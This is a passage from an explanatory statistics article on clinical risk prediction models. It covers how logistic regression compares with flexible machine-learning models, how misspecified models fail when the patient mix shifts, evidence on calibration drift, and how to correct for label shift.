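The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. Flexible models make more random error, so they tend to predict better only when the sample is large enough. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that clinical tables tend to favour logistic regression because they usually have small or moderate samples, noisy measurements and a few predictors with nearly linear effects. They cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. If a logistic regression needed 200 deaths, the forest might need 4,000. At a death rate of 10%, that means 40,000 patients instead of 2,000.

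Some of the registries that Shaktah and colleagues used are that large, but the typical study in the 2019 review was smaller. Noise similarly hides the curves and interactions that a flexible model could otherwise learn.

The claim that flexible models need more data is well supported for random forests, but it may not hold for foundation models, which are trained in advance. In Ebrahim's simulation, foundation models did best with few patients and many predictors. Presumably their training on artificial tables already favors plausible relations between predictors and outcomes, so their predictions depend less on the patient sample. The logistic regression was overconfident in small samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the differences in log odds it predicted between patients should typically have been about a quarter smaller.

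The choice of measure also matters, because one model can outperform another on rankings but only match it on calibration, or the reverse. Shaktah and colleagues compared rankings, while Ebrahim mainly compared calibration.

A simple model still needs plenty of data. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth and its predictions were, within set limits, neither too high nor too low overall and neither too extreme nor too moderate. With samples of 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, only about three quarters of the logistic regressions met this standard, even when they had the right form. At a 3% event rate, half or fewer did.

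### How wrong forms enter practice

Methods researchers built most of the logistic regressions in these comparisons. Those in medical journals are often cruder. In *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020. In 100 of them, the researchers did not report checking whether continuous predictors, such as age or blood pressure, had straight-line effects. Of these studies, 38 assumed straight lines, and the other 62 split at least one continuous predictor into categories.

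Of the 118 studies, 67 used categories, including five that did examine the form. Of these 67, 40 used only two groups, and 56 gave no reason for their cut-offs. Suppose the true risk of death is 4% at age 50, 8% at ages 64 and 66, and 24% at age 90. A model that uses only whether a patient is over 65 might predict a 5% risk for everyone below that age and 14% for everyone above it. The predicted risk almost triples between 64 and 66, where the true risk hardly changes, and the prediction for a 90-year-old is little more than half the true risk.

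Categories are popular partly because they make a score easy to add up. One team in the review explained that nobody could do the calculation for continuous variables in their head. A points score can lose less accuracy by using more groups, but each extra group adds a coefficient, so fitting the model requires data from more patients.

The studies in the review had a median of only four events per candidate coefficient. The median was 10.4 in studies that examined the functional form and 3.6 in those that didn't, so some researchers may have had too little data to check it usefully. Only nine studies reported a sample-size calculation, and none of the nine allowed for curved relationships.

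Ma and colleagues also found that 81 of the 118 papers left out the intercept or all of the coefficients. Nobody could calculate a patient's risk from those papers, so the usual argument for readable models did not apply to them.

### Checking for curves

The easiest check is to plot the outcome against each continuous predictor. Individual outcomes are 0 or 1, so the analyst divides the patients into groups, by potassium level for example, and calculates the observed risk in each group. The plot should show log odds, because a logistic regression is a straight line on that scale. In the potassium example, risks of 20%, 5% and 20% become log odds of −1.4, −2.9 and −1.4, which form an obvious V.

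With few events, the plot shows mostly noise. If 40 of 1,000 patients die and the analyst splits the patients into ten groups, each group averages four deaths. Even if potassium had no effect, one group could easily have one death and another eight, and their odds of death would then differ by a factor of more than eight. Using fewer groups reduces the noise but can hide the curve.

The plot also ignores the other predictors. Patients with high potassium may have a high risk because many of them have kidney disease, and the curve might change once the model includes kidney function. Of the 18 studies in the review that examined the form of the relationship, ten looked at one predictor at a time, and only one adjusted for the others. Ma and colleagues recommend also plotting the errors that remain after fitting the model.

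The next step is to fit a curve and see whether it predicts better than the line. A restricted cubic spline divides the range of a predictor at a few points, called knots. It fits a cubic curve between neighbouring knots, joins the pieces smoothly, and continues as a straight line beyond the outermost knots, where there are few patients. Three to five knots are often enough. A straight line has one coefficient for the predictor, a spline with three knots has two, and a spline with five knots has four.

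The comparison can use the average loss R̂ defined earlier:

test statistic = 2n × (R̂ of the straight line − R̂ of the spline)

If the true relation is a straight line and the spline has one extra coefficient, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples. In the potassium example, the average loss is about 0.423 for the best straight line and 0.400 for a curve with the right shape. With 300 patients, of whom 45 die, the statistic would be about 14, which is clear evidence of a curve. With 60 patients and nine deaths, it would be about 3, and the test would miss the curve more than half the time. A statistic below 3.84 in a sample that small is therefore not good evidence that the straight line fits.

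If an analyst tests for curvature in 20 predictors that all have straight-line effects, about one will appear curved by chance. It is safer to decide in advance which predictors get a spline, based on medical knowledge and the number of events.

### Interactions and subgroups

An analyst can test for an interaction with the same statistic by adding the product of two predictors to the model. But twenty predictors make 190 pairs, and even if none of them interacted, testing each at the 5% level would flag nine or ten on average. It makes more sense to test a few interactions that doctors consider plausible, such as the one between CA125 and menopause in ROMA.

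Detecting an interaction also takes more events than detecting a curve, because the evidence comes from patients with unusual combinations. If each of two independent signs is present in 20% of patients, only 4% have both. Among 100 deaths there might be four such patients, which is too few to show whether having both signs raises the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Plotting calibration by subgroup can reveal faults that are not visible in the overall plot. For example, a plot for patients with normal potassium would show the flat model's fault. The subgroups should include ranges of the important predictors, as well as sex, age and ethnicity. The plots should use patients whose data were not used to fit the model, since even a bad model can look well calibrated on the data used to fit it.

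Dividing patients into subgroups soon leaves too few events in each to check the model's fit precisely. Even if the predicted risks in a subgroup are exactly right and add up to ten deaths, the actual number could be anywhere from 4 to 17. Statistical tests don't solve this problem, because passing one rules out large calibration errors better than small ones. Ebrahim ran several tests on test sets with roughly 50 to 300 events. When the average calibration error was one percentage point, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed events in ten risk groups, detected it 35% of the time. The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test, which also uses the patients' predictors, performed best and detected it 56% of the time. When the error was five points, several tests detected it 98% of the time.

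A model can perform poorly in a subgroup for reasons other than its form. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) studied heart transplants and found that AUROC was 0.03 to 0.07 lower for Black recipients than for white recipients. The gap appeared in every model they evaluated, simple or flexible, so adding more curves would probably not have helped. They suspect that the predictors and the data are the cause.

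### Comparing with a flexible benchmark

The last check is to fit a flexible model, such as boosted trees, to the same predictors and see how much better it does on patients not used to fit either model. Both models need sensible treatment of missing values, and the comparison should include the Brier score or average loss as well as AUROC.

The result is easier to interpret with the error accounting given earlier. If the flexible model has almost no approximation error, then

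gap = approximation error of the simple model − extra random error of the flexible model

where the gap is how much worse the simple model's average loss is. A clear gap means that the simple model is missing something. A gap of zero can mean that it is missing nothing, or that the flexible model had too few patients to learn what it is missing. With very few events, the flexible model may even do worse, and the check then says almost nothing about the form.

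A small test set makes a model's measured accuracy less certain. Pigot and colleagues had 859 deaths in their test set, and the 95% interval for each AUROC extended about 0.02 either way. With a tenth as many deaths, it would extend about 0.06. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but with that few deaths a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

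### Readable models that bend

If the checks reveal a curve, the smallest change is to use a spline for one or two predictors and straight lines for the rest. The model stays readable because a doctor can read a graph of the curve, though not the spline's coefficients directly.

A generalised additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, gives every continuous predictor its own curve. To stop the curves from following random noise, a common fitting procedure minimises

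average loss + Σ λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

The integral measures how much the curve fⱼ bends, and the constant λⱼ sets the penalty for bending. A very large λⱼ makes the curve a straight line, so logistic regression is a special case. The software chooses each λⱼ from the data. Pairwise terms are surfaces, which a reader can inspect as contour plots or heat maps.

Pigot and colleagues compared these options for predicting death within a year of a heart transplant. They fitted the models to 32,543 patients who had transplants between 2000 and 2016, tuned them on patients from the next three years, and tested them on 9,255 patients from 2020 to 2022. They used IMPACT, an older points score, as published.

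| Model | What it can represent | Size | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT points score | steps | 12 predictors | 0.619 |
| Logistic regression | straight lines | 22 predictors | 0.620 |
| Additive model | curves | 22 terms | 0.645 |
| Explainable boosting machine | curves and 20 pairs | 42 terms | 0.647 |
| Short chart derived from boosted trees | curves | 11 terms | 0.646 |
| Boosted trees | curves and any interactions | 22 predictors | 0.646 |

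Boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.026, and the additive model closed nearly all of that gap with curves alone. The explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves and pairwise terms from boosted trees, gained only another 0.002. Logistic regression therefore lost accuracy mainly because it fits straight lines, and adding interactions could help only a little. The fitting data included 3,451 deaths, or about 157 per predictor, which was enough to fit the curves.

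The short chart is a nomogram, on which a doctor adds up points for each predictor value and reads off a risk. To make it, Pigot and colleagues extracted a curve for each predictor and a surface for each pair from the boosted trees, by averaging over the other predictors. They then used a penalised regression on the actual outcomes to select which curves and surfaces to keep, and refitted the shapes of those. The chart has no interactions. Shortening worked less well for a random forest, where an eight-term chart had an AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.642 for the forest itself.

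None of the models in the table is very good at ranking these patients, and those with reported calibration predicted too many deaths. Logistic regression predicted about 1,040 deaths, boosted trees about 980 and the short chart about 950, compared with the 859 that occurred.

Curves bring much less in some datasets. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, used a public dataset of 70,692 people to predict diabetes from 21 health indicators. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.825, an additive model 0.829 and a model with pairwise terms 0.831. Boosted trees and a neural network, neither tuned, did no better than logistic regression. By contrast, in a non-medical dataset on bicycle hire, where strong interactions are likely, the typical error fell from 142 with a linear model to 100 with curves and 49 with pairwise terms. An analyst can't know in advance which case a new medical dataset will resemble, which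 is a good reason to run the benchmark.

Fitting curves also requires more events. In Ebrahim's simulation, the additive model had the worst calibration of any method at 200 patients, with an average error of 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the penalised logistic regression. The additive model had to estimate up to 26 coefficients, while the logistic regression had eight, and at a 10% event rate there were only about 20 events. With so few events, it seems better to keep the straight lines, except for one or two curves that doctors already expect.

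The curves can also become too irregular to read. Koike shows additive models whose curves jump suddenly and whose surfaces have ragged contours, and doubts that anyone could check them against medical knowledge. Koike's alternative allows each pair of predictors only a single smooth hill or valley. On the diabetes data, a model with 15 such terms had an AUROC of 0.824 and was no more accurate than logistic regression. Other options are to use stronger smoothing penalties or, when medical knowledge supports it, to require a curve to rise or fall throughout.

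### Most tests use patients like those in the source data

Nearly all of these comparisons measure accuracy on patients from the source population. Shaktah and colleagues split each dataset into fitting and test patients, and Koike did so five times. In his main simulation, Ebrahim drew the test patients from the same simulated population as the fitting patients. *TabArena* (2025), a large public benchmark for methods that predict from tabular data, leaves dataset shift and very small datasets to future versions.

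The heart transplant study is a partial exception. Between the fitting and test periods, the share of patients in intensive care before their transplant rose from 30% to 55%, and the additive model still did as well as boosted trees. But all the patients came from the same American registry. Ebrahim also tested models on real data in which the event rate differed between populations, and every model's predicted risks were badly wrong until he recalibrated them using data from local patients.

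Testing on patients similar to the source patients can overstate a model's accuracy in other populations, especially if the model is misspecified. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation is most accurate where the source patients are most common. If the test patients have the same mix of predictor values, most of them also fall where the line fits well.

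## Why a poorly fitting model gets worse when the patients change

A straight line fitted to a curved relation can have a much larger average error when a kind of patient that was rare in the source data is common in the target population. This can happen even if no patient's risk has changed.

### The line that least squares finds

The algebra is simplest for linear regression with one predictor. Let f(x) be the true risk of patients with predictor value x, and let Y be the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Least squares chooses the intercept a and slope b that minimise the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. With unlimited source data, that average is

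E[(Y − a − bX)²] = E[(Y − f(X))²] + E[(f(X) − a − bX)²]

where E means the average over source patients. There is no cross term, because the outcomes of patients with the same X average f(X). The first term on the right is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from X, and it doesn't depend on a or b. Least squares therefore converges to the line that minimises the second term, the mean squared gap between the line and the true risk. Statisticians call this line the projection of f. Its coefficients are

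b = Cov(X, f(X)) / Var(X)

a = E[f(X)] − b E[X]

Both formulas involve the distribution of X. If f is itself a line, α + βX, then Cov(X, f(X)) = β Var(X), so the variance cancels and b = β and a = α in every population. If f is curved, the variance doesn't cancel, and both coefficients can change with the patient mix.

Buja, Berk and colleagues state the general result for any number of predictors in *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014). Among populations that share the same f, the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the predictors if and only if f is nonlinear. They cite a 1980 paper by the econometrician Halbert White for an earlier version.

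"Linear" covers more than straight lines here. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) applies the same argument to any weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, which could include a spline with fixed knots. The patient mix doesn't matter if some choice of coefficients reproduces the true relationship f exactly.

### Three age groups

Suppose patients fall into three age groups, x = 0, 1 and 2, and each group's true risk is the same at every hospital. The source hospital has mostly young patients and the target hospital mostly old ones.

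| Age group | True risk | Share of source | Share of target | Line fitted to source | Best line for target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 15% | 40% | 40% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 30.9% | 38.2% |

In the source, X has a variance of 0.44 and a covariance with the true risk of 0.05, so the slope is 0.05 / 0.44, or 11.4 percentage points per age group. The mean squared gap between this line and the true risk is 0.0018 in the source and 0.0050 in the target, where the line predicts an average risk of 24.1% and the true average is 27%. The best line for the target has a mean squared gap of 0.0018 there. Almost two thirds of the source line's error in the target therefore comes from using a line fitted to the source instead of the target, and no straight line could avoid the rest.

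The true risk rises by 5 points from the first group to the second and by 25 points from the second to the third. The slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of these two steps. The steep step gets 32% of the weight in the source and 68% in the target, where more patients are old. If both steps were 15 points, the slope would be 15 points in both populations.

The source line is also 9.1 points too low for the oldest patients, compared with 1.8 points for the youngest. Least squares makes the total error of these two groups equal, and since the oldest group has a fifth as many patients in the source, its error per patient is five times as large. In the target, that group is half of all patients. If the target hospital offered a treatment to everyone with a risk above 35%, nobody would qualify under the source line, although half of the patients should.

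The usual measures of accuracy could mislead someone comparing the two hospitals. The source line's AUROC is 0.64 in the source and 0.67 in the target, so it appears to rank patients better in the target even though its predicted risks get worse. Its Brier score rises from 0.122 to 0.185, mostly because older patients' outcomes are harder to predict. Even a model that predicted the true risks would have its score rise from 0.120 to 0.180.

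A misspecified model can sometimes do better on new patients than on those it was fitted to. In a hospital with even younger patients, in proportions of 90%, 8% and 2%, the source line's gap would be 0.0006, a third of its value in the source. A line fitted to that hospital's own patients would have a smaller gap of 0.0004. The source line can never do better than the best line for the target patients, but it may do well if most of them are of the kind it fits.

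Adding an x² term removes the problem in this example. The formula 0.10 − 0.05x + 0.10x² gives exactly 10%, 15% and 40%, and least squares would find it with enough patients from either hospital.

### Logistic regression and the likelihood version

Most clinical models are logistic regressions, which minimise the average logarithmic loss instead of the squared error. The same argument works with a different measure of the gap. If a model predicts p(x) for patients whose true risk is f(x), its average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

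D(x) = f(x) ln[f(x) / p(x)] + (1 − f(x)) ln[(1 − f(x)) / (1 − p(x))]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p(x) = f(x) and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, logistic regression converges to the coefficients that minimise the average of D over the source patients.

Lecture notes from Stanford University derive the general principle that maximum likelihood under a wrong model finds the version of the model with the smallest divergence from the truth. They cite White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982) for the rigorous conditions. Shimodaira's "Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function" (2000) applies the idea to a change of population. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives the best fit in large samples if the model has the right form, but it generally finds the wrong coefficients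 for the target population if the model is misspecified. Shimodaira's remedy is to weight the source patients, as a later section explains.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that if one set of coefficients reproduces the true risks, it remains the best fit when the mix of patients changes. For patients with any given x, those coefficients have an average loss at least as low as any others, because D(x) can't be negative. The same is therefore true for any mixture of patients. A misspecified model has no set of coefficients that is best for every kind of patient, so fitting it means accepting a higher loss for some kinds to get a lower loss for others, and the best compromise depends on how many patients there are of each kind.

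In the age example, the log odds rise by 0.46 between the first two groups and by 1.33 between the last two, so logistic regression is also misspecified, though less badly than the straight line. It predicts 8.8%, 18.1% and 33.8% for the three age groups when fitted to the source, and 6.1%, 17.0% and 39.2% when fitted to the target. The source model's average D is 0.0027 in the source and 0.0057 in the target, where the best logistic regression would have an average of 0.0018.

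Some relations are curved on only one of the two scales, risk or log odds. Risks of 10%, 18% and 31% rise by unequal steps, but their log odds rise by nearly equal ones. A change in the age mix would therefore affect a linear regression but have almost no effect on a logistic regression.

Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, state the result more cautiously and include logistic regression. The best coefficients are the same for both populations if the model is correctly specified, but may differ if it isn't. A curved relation can make the model's predictions worse, and how much worse depends on whether the new patients are in the part of the curve that the model fits badly.

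### Coefficients partly describe the patient mix

In logistic regressions from the two hospitals, moving up one age group multiplies the odds of the outcome by 2.3 at the first and by 3.2 at the second. The coefficients differ because the hospitals have different patients, even though any given patient would have the same risk at either one. An auditor comparing the regressions might naturally but wrongly conclude that age is more dangerous at the second hospital, perhaps because it treats old people badly.

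Buja and colleagues conclude that two studies can use the same predictors, outcome and model and get different coefficients without contradicting each other. When a coefficient varies between the studies pooled in a meta-analysis, the reason may be that the model is misspecified and the studies included different mixes of people.

With one predictor, an auditor could notice the different age distributions and suspect the cause. With several predictors this is much harder, because the hospitals can differ in which characteristics occur together. In the earlier example, the risk is 50% for patients with both low blood pressure and fast breathing and 10% for everyone else. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 20% of patients have low blood pressure and 20% have fast breathing. At the first hospital the signs are independent, so 4% of patients have both. At the second they tend to occur together,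 and 16% have both. A linear regression without an interaction term would add 8 percentage points for each sign at the first hospital and 18 points at the second. The usual table of patient characteristics would be identical for the two hospitals, because it lists one variable at a time.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that standard regression theory treats the predictor values as fixed and doesn't consider their distribution. An auditor relying on that theory would therefore get no warning of this problem. In *Models as Approximations — Part II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) define a coefficient as well specified if its value doesn't depend on the distribution of the predictors. The definition also covers logistic regression, and they expect most coefficients from real data to fail it to some degree.

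So when coefficients differ between two hospitals, the auditor should also compare the observed risk in similar patients at each. In the age example, the risks in the three age groups would be 10%, 15% and 40% at both hospitals, apart from chance variation. In the example with two signs, the auditor would compare patients with neither sign, one or both. If the risks match but the coefficients differ, the model's form is probably the cause. This check needs enough patients in each group.

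The ordinary standard errors of the coefficients can also be wrong. Two random samples from the same hospital will have slightly different age mixes, and if the relation between age and outcome is curved, that difference alone makes the fitted slopes differ. Buja and colleagues show that this would happen even if the predictors determined the outcome completely. The usual formula leaves out this source of variation, so they recommend either White's "sandwich" formula, which includes it, or a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole patients and refits the model.

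Their main example isn't medical, but it shows that the choice of formula can matter. In a regression relating homelessness to the characteristics of 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.32 for the share of industrial buildings, which put the coefficient 2.8 standard errors from zero. The sandwich formula gave 0.59, which put it only 1.5 standard errors from zero. For median income, the usual standard error was too large instead. An auditor can use a better standard error to judge how precisely a hospital's data determine its own best line, but it doesn't make lines from two different populations comparable.

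Misspecification can also be undetectable in the source data. If the source hospital had no patients in the oldest age group, a straight line through the remaining risks of 10% and 15% would fit perfectly and pass every check for curvature. The line would then predict a 20% risk for the oldest patients at another hospital, half their true risk. Buja and colleagues point out that a model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range of predictor values, because almost any curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Checks in patients aged 40 to 60 therefore can't establish that a model fits patients outside that range.

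### What happens as models become more flexible

The result so far applies to models with a fixed number of coefficients. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends it to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a patient's outcome from those of similar source patients. A formula called the kernel measures similarity, and the choice of kernel determines which relations the method can represent. One kernel gives ordinary linear models, others give smooth curves, and another approximates very large neural networks, so the theory covers models that range widely in flexibility.

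The kernel method provably converges to a projection, as least squares does. Of the functions the kernel allows, it finds the one closest to the true relation on average across the source patients. If the kernel allows the true relation, the patient mix doesn't affect the answer. Otherwise, even a flexible method gives an answer that depends on the mix. This happens, for example, when the risk jumps at some threshold and the kernel allows only smooth functions.

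This also helps to explain why earlier researchers found flexible methods to be robust. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, most of the earlier theory assumed that the model could represent the true relation, in which case a change in the patient mix does no lasting harm to a simple model either. They argue that very large models are robust because added capacity brings a misspecified model closer to the true relation, so it behaves more like a correct one.

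A simple inequality shows how this works. Let R be the largest ratio between a group's share of the target and its share of the source. With unlimited data,

gap in target ≤ R × gap in source

because no group's contribution to the average can grow by more than a factor of R. In the age example, the oldest group goes from 10% to 50%, so R is 5. The source line's gap in the target can't exceed 5 × 0.0018 = 0.009, and it is in fact 0.0050. A more flexible model with a tenth of the source gap would also have a tenth of the limit. If some target patients are of a kind that never occurs in the source, R is infinite and the inequality gives no protection, however well the model fits the source.

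### Whether simple models withstand change better

Dockès and colleagues argue that flexible models can often be more robust to dataset shift, because a model with too rigid a form may fit only a limited range of patients. Many people expect a simple model to work better at another hospital because it has learned only the main effects, but Dockès and colleagues list this among the misconceptions about dataset shift.

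They illustrate this with simulated patients who have two measurements. Age affects both the measurements and the chance of disease, and the target patients are older than the source patients. A flexible classifier, which can draw a curved boundary between sick and healthy people, works well in both populations. A linear classifier works well on the source patients but poorly on the older ones, because its straight boundary is in the wrong place for them. They report a similar advantage for a flexible model in real data from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort discussed in a later section.

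The simulation is close to a pure covariate shift with plenty of data, where the theory favours flexible models. A hospital might still do better with a simple model for three reasons, of which small samples are the easiest to quantify. Suppose a flexible model estimates a separate risk for each of the three age groups, so it has no approximation error. With 100 source patients, only ten are in the oldest group, and the model's estimate of their risk is typically about 15 percentage points off. Averaged over the target patients, its mean squared gap is about 0.0135, compared with 0.0113 for the straight line, including the line's own random error. With 1,000 source patients, the flexible model does better, with a gap of 0.0013 compared with 0.0056 for the line.

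The break-even point rises from about 90 source patients when the new patients resemble the old ones to about 140 when they come from the target population. Dockès and colleagues are right that more patients from the same source won't correct a misspecified model, and that dataset shift isn't a small-sample problem in itself. But a small sample handicaps a flexible model more when the population shifts towards rare patients, because the model has few of them to learn from.

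Flexible models can also predict poorly outside the range of the source data. If the source had no patients in the oldest group, boosted trees would predict the same 15% risk for that group as for the middle group, while the straight line would predict 20%. The line is closer to the true 40%, but only because the risk happens to keep rising. If it had levelled off at 15%, the trees would have been right. Neither model would have been fitted to any data from the oldest group, so the choice between them should rest on medical knowledge.

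Perhaps the most serious objection is that a flexible model can learn patterns that exist only at the source hospital. For example, doctors there might order a certain blood test at night only for patients who worry them, while another hospital tests everybody at 6 a.m. A neural network given the time of each test could learn that tests at night predict death. A logistic regression with a straight-line effect for the hour would have trouble representing that pattern, so it would be less likely to make the resulting errors at the second hospital. However, this is a concept shift, because patients with the same test time have different risks at the two hospitals. Simple models can also learn local patterns, as the logistic regression for pneumonia did with asthma, but a reader is more likely to spot them.

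### What happened to real models over time

The best direct evidence comes from US veterans' hospitals. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, fitted seven models to admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but all overestimated the risk. The overestimation grew over time for the regression models and stayed small and stable for the machine learning models. The random forest and the neural network also remained better calibrated across the range of predicted risks.

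This result favours flexible models, but it doesn't test the theory cleanly. The frequency of kidney injury changed over the period, and Davis and colleagues found a strong link between that change and the growing overestimation. They associated the differences between methods with changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. Such changes, called concept shift, can harm a model of any form.

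A companion study of deaths within 30 days is closer to the theory. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) tested seven models, fitted to admissions from 2006, on admissions from 2007 to 2013. The models' ability to rank patients by risk was again stable. Calibration was stable for the neural network but declined for every other model. Here the researchers linked the decline to a changing mix of patients, not to changes in the outcome rate or in the effects of the predictors. If the regressions were misspecified, the projection result would predict roughly this pattern, including the stable ranking.

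A penalised logistic regression drifted less than the other regressions. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis covering both outcomes, Davis (2017) describes the penalised model's drift as similar to the random forest's. The penalty doesn't add curves or interactions, so the wrong form can't be the only reason the regressions drifted. Davis still concludes that regression models need checking and updating more often than machine learning models. The data for both outcomes come from the same hospital system, so the results are less independent than those of two separate studies would be.

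Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Several of them report the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the new patients' outcomes on the log odds of their predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme, and a higher one means that they are too moderate. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes logistic regression as often keeping its calibration when the data shift. It cites a study of hospital readmission by Iwagami and colleagues, in which the slopes for logistic regression stayed near 1 in later patients, while those for boosted trees and random forests were between 0.88 and 0.93. Slopes in that range indicate a modest error, since two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of ten have true odds that differ by a factor of about eight.

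The same review contains counterexamples. Boosted trees and a neural network had slopes of 0.979 and 0.995 in one study, and a logistic regression for deaths among dialysis patients had a slope of 1.567 in another. The review attributes a random forest's slope of 1.412 to overfitting, but overfitting normally makes predictions too extreme, which gives a slope below 1. These studies vary too much to support a general ranking of the methods.

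Flexible models can fail badly. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer, a random forest had an AUROC of nearly 0.90 in patients from another area. But its calibration slope was 0.304, so a tenfold difference in predicted odds corresponded to only a twofold difference in actual odds. The model also predicted about 1.6 times as many events as occurred.

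Two more recent comparisons favour flexible models, though neither is strong evidence about a change in patient mix. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* tested models on a hospital's patients from a later year, 2018. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.816 and logistic regression 0.806, with Brier scores of 0.119 and 0.121. A gap that small may have existed before any change in the patients. In *Automated classification of clinical diagnoses in electronic health records using transformer*, the accuracy of a logistic regression on UK Biobank data fell from 71.2% for 2006–2010 to 65.3% for 2016–2020. The researchers attribute the decline to the model's simplicity, new electrocardiogram equipment and changing clinical practice. New equipment can change what a measurement means, which is a different problem from having older or sicker patients.

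A hospital choosing a model should care mostly about how accurate it is on new patients, rather than how much accuracy it lost when the patients changed. A flexible model that starts with a lower error than a simple one and loses the same amount of accuracy is still the better choice for the new patients. The loss is more useful for deciding how often to recheck the model.

A change in the patient mix may not be the main reason a model's predictions get worse after a hospital starts using it. *Validation is not enough*, which followed clinical AI systems over time, found that calibration deteriorated earlier and further than AUROC. The deterioration was more strongly associated with changes in workflow, such as more missing inputs and late data, than with the patients' demographics or the frequency of the outcome. These are associations, and demographics are a crude summary of a patient mix,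 so they could miss the kind of change in the two-sign example. Still, a hospital whose model starts to predict poorly should check its data feeds before it blames the model's linear form.

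## How to tell what kind of change has occurred

Once a hospital has ruled out faulty data feeds, it needs to know how its patients differ from the source patients, because each kind of shift calls for a different correction. The easiest step is to find out how patients got into each dataset, which takes only the study protocol and some questions. Next, the hospital can compare the predictors in the two datasets, which doesn't require outcomes. To check whether the risks have changed, it needs outcomes from its own patients.

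### How patients entered the data

If researchers chose patients for the source study by measured predictors, for example by setting an age limit, the result is covariate shift. Choosing patients by outcome causes label shift. In a case-control study, for example, researchers recruit set numbers of people with and without a disease, so half the participants may have a disease that affects 1% of the population. Analysts create the same shift when they duplicate rare cases to balance a dataset. Selection on an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome or the measurements is worse because it can cause concept shift, a change in the risk of patients with the same predictor values.

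Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a model predicts a tumour's volume from a CT image. The image measurement is the sum of the volume, the dose of contrast agent, which the model doesn't know, and some noise. If researchers discard poor images, the relation between image and volume stays valid because selection depends only on the image. If patients who had a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, the relation changes.

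Suppose, for example, that tumour volumes are 2 or 3 units, doses are 1 or 2, all four combinations are equally common and there is no noise. A measurement of 4 can come from a small tumour with a high dose or a large one with a low dose, so the average volume at that measurement is 2.5. If the source contains only high-dose patients, every measurement of 4 comes from a small tumour and the model predicts 2. This prediction is too low by 0.5 on average at a hospital that uses both doses. Recording the dose would turn the problem into a covariate shift, which a model could handle if the source included some low-dose patients.

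A second research dataset may not reveal the problem. Dockès and colleagues point out that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will probably be scarce in every study.

The hospital should also ask how staff measured and recorded the data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), a change in what doctors record, or when, can alter both the recorded predictors and the risk given those predictors, even if the disease and the patients stay the same.

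### Correcting for label shift

Label shift has a simple correction, if it is the only change. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease are the overall odds multiplied by how much more common the patient's measurements are among people with the disease than among people without it. Label shift changes only the overall odds. If the disease affects a proportion πₛ of the source and πₜ of the target, then

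target odds = source odds × [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

Suppose a model fitted to a case-control study, in which half the participants had the disease, gives a patient a risk of 60%, or odds of 1.5. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the odds become 1.5 × (1/9) = 0.167, which is a risk of 14%. In a logistic regression, this adjustment means subtracting ln 9, or 2.2, from the intercept and leaving the other coefficients unchanged.

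The difficult part is estimating the disease frequency, πₜ. Dockès and colleagues say that a few examples are often enough, while Wan and colleagues say that an accurate estimate is hard to get in clinical practice. If 20 of 200 patients in the clinic have the disease, the 95% interval for πₜ runs from about 6% to 15%, and the corrected risk for this patient could be from 9% to 21%. That range may be precise enough for some decisions but not others.

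A hospital can also estimate πₜ without outcomes, because label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. In Moore's study, ROMA marked 92.3% of the postmenopausal women with malignant or borderline tumours as high risk, and 25.3% of those with benign masses. If it marks 32% of the women in a new clinic as high risk, the proportion with malignant or borderline tumours should be (0.32 − 0.253) / (0.923 − 0.253), or 10%. This calculation assumes label shift, so it can't show that label shift occurred.

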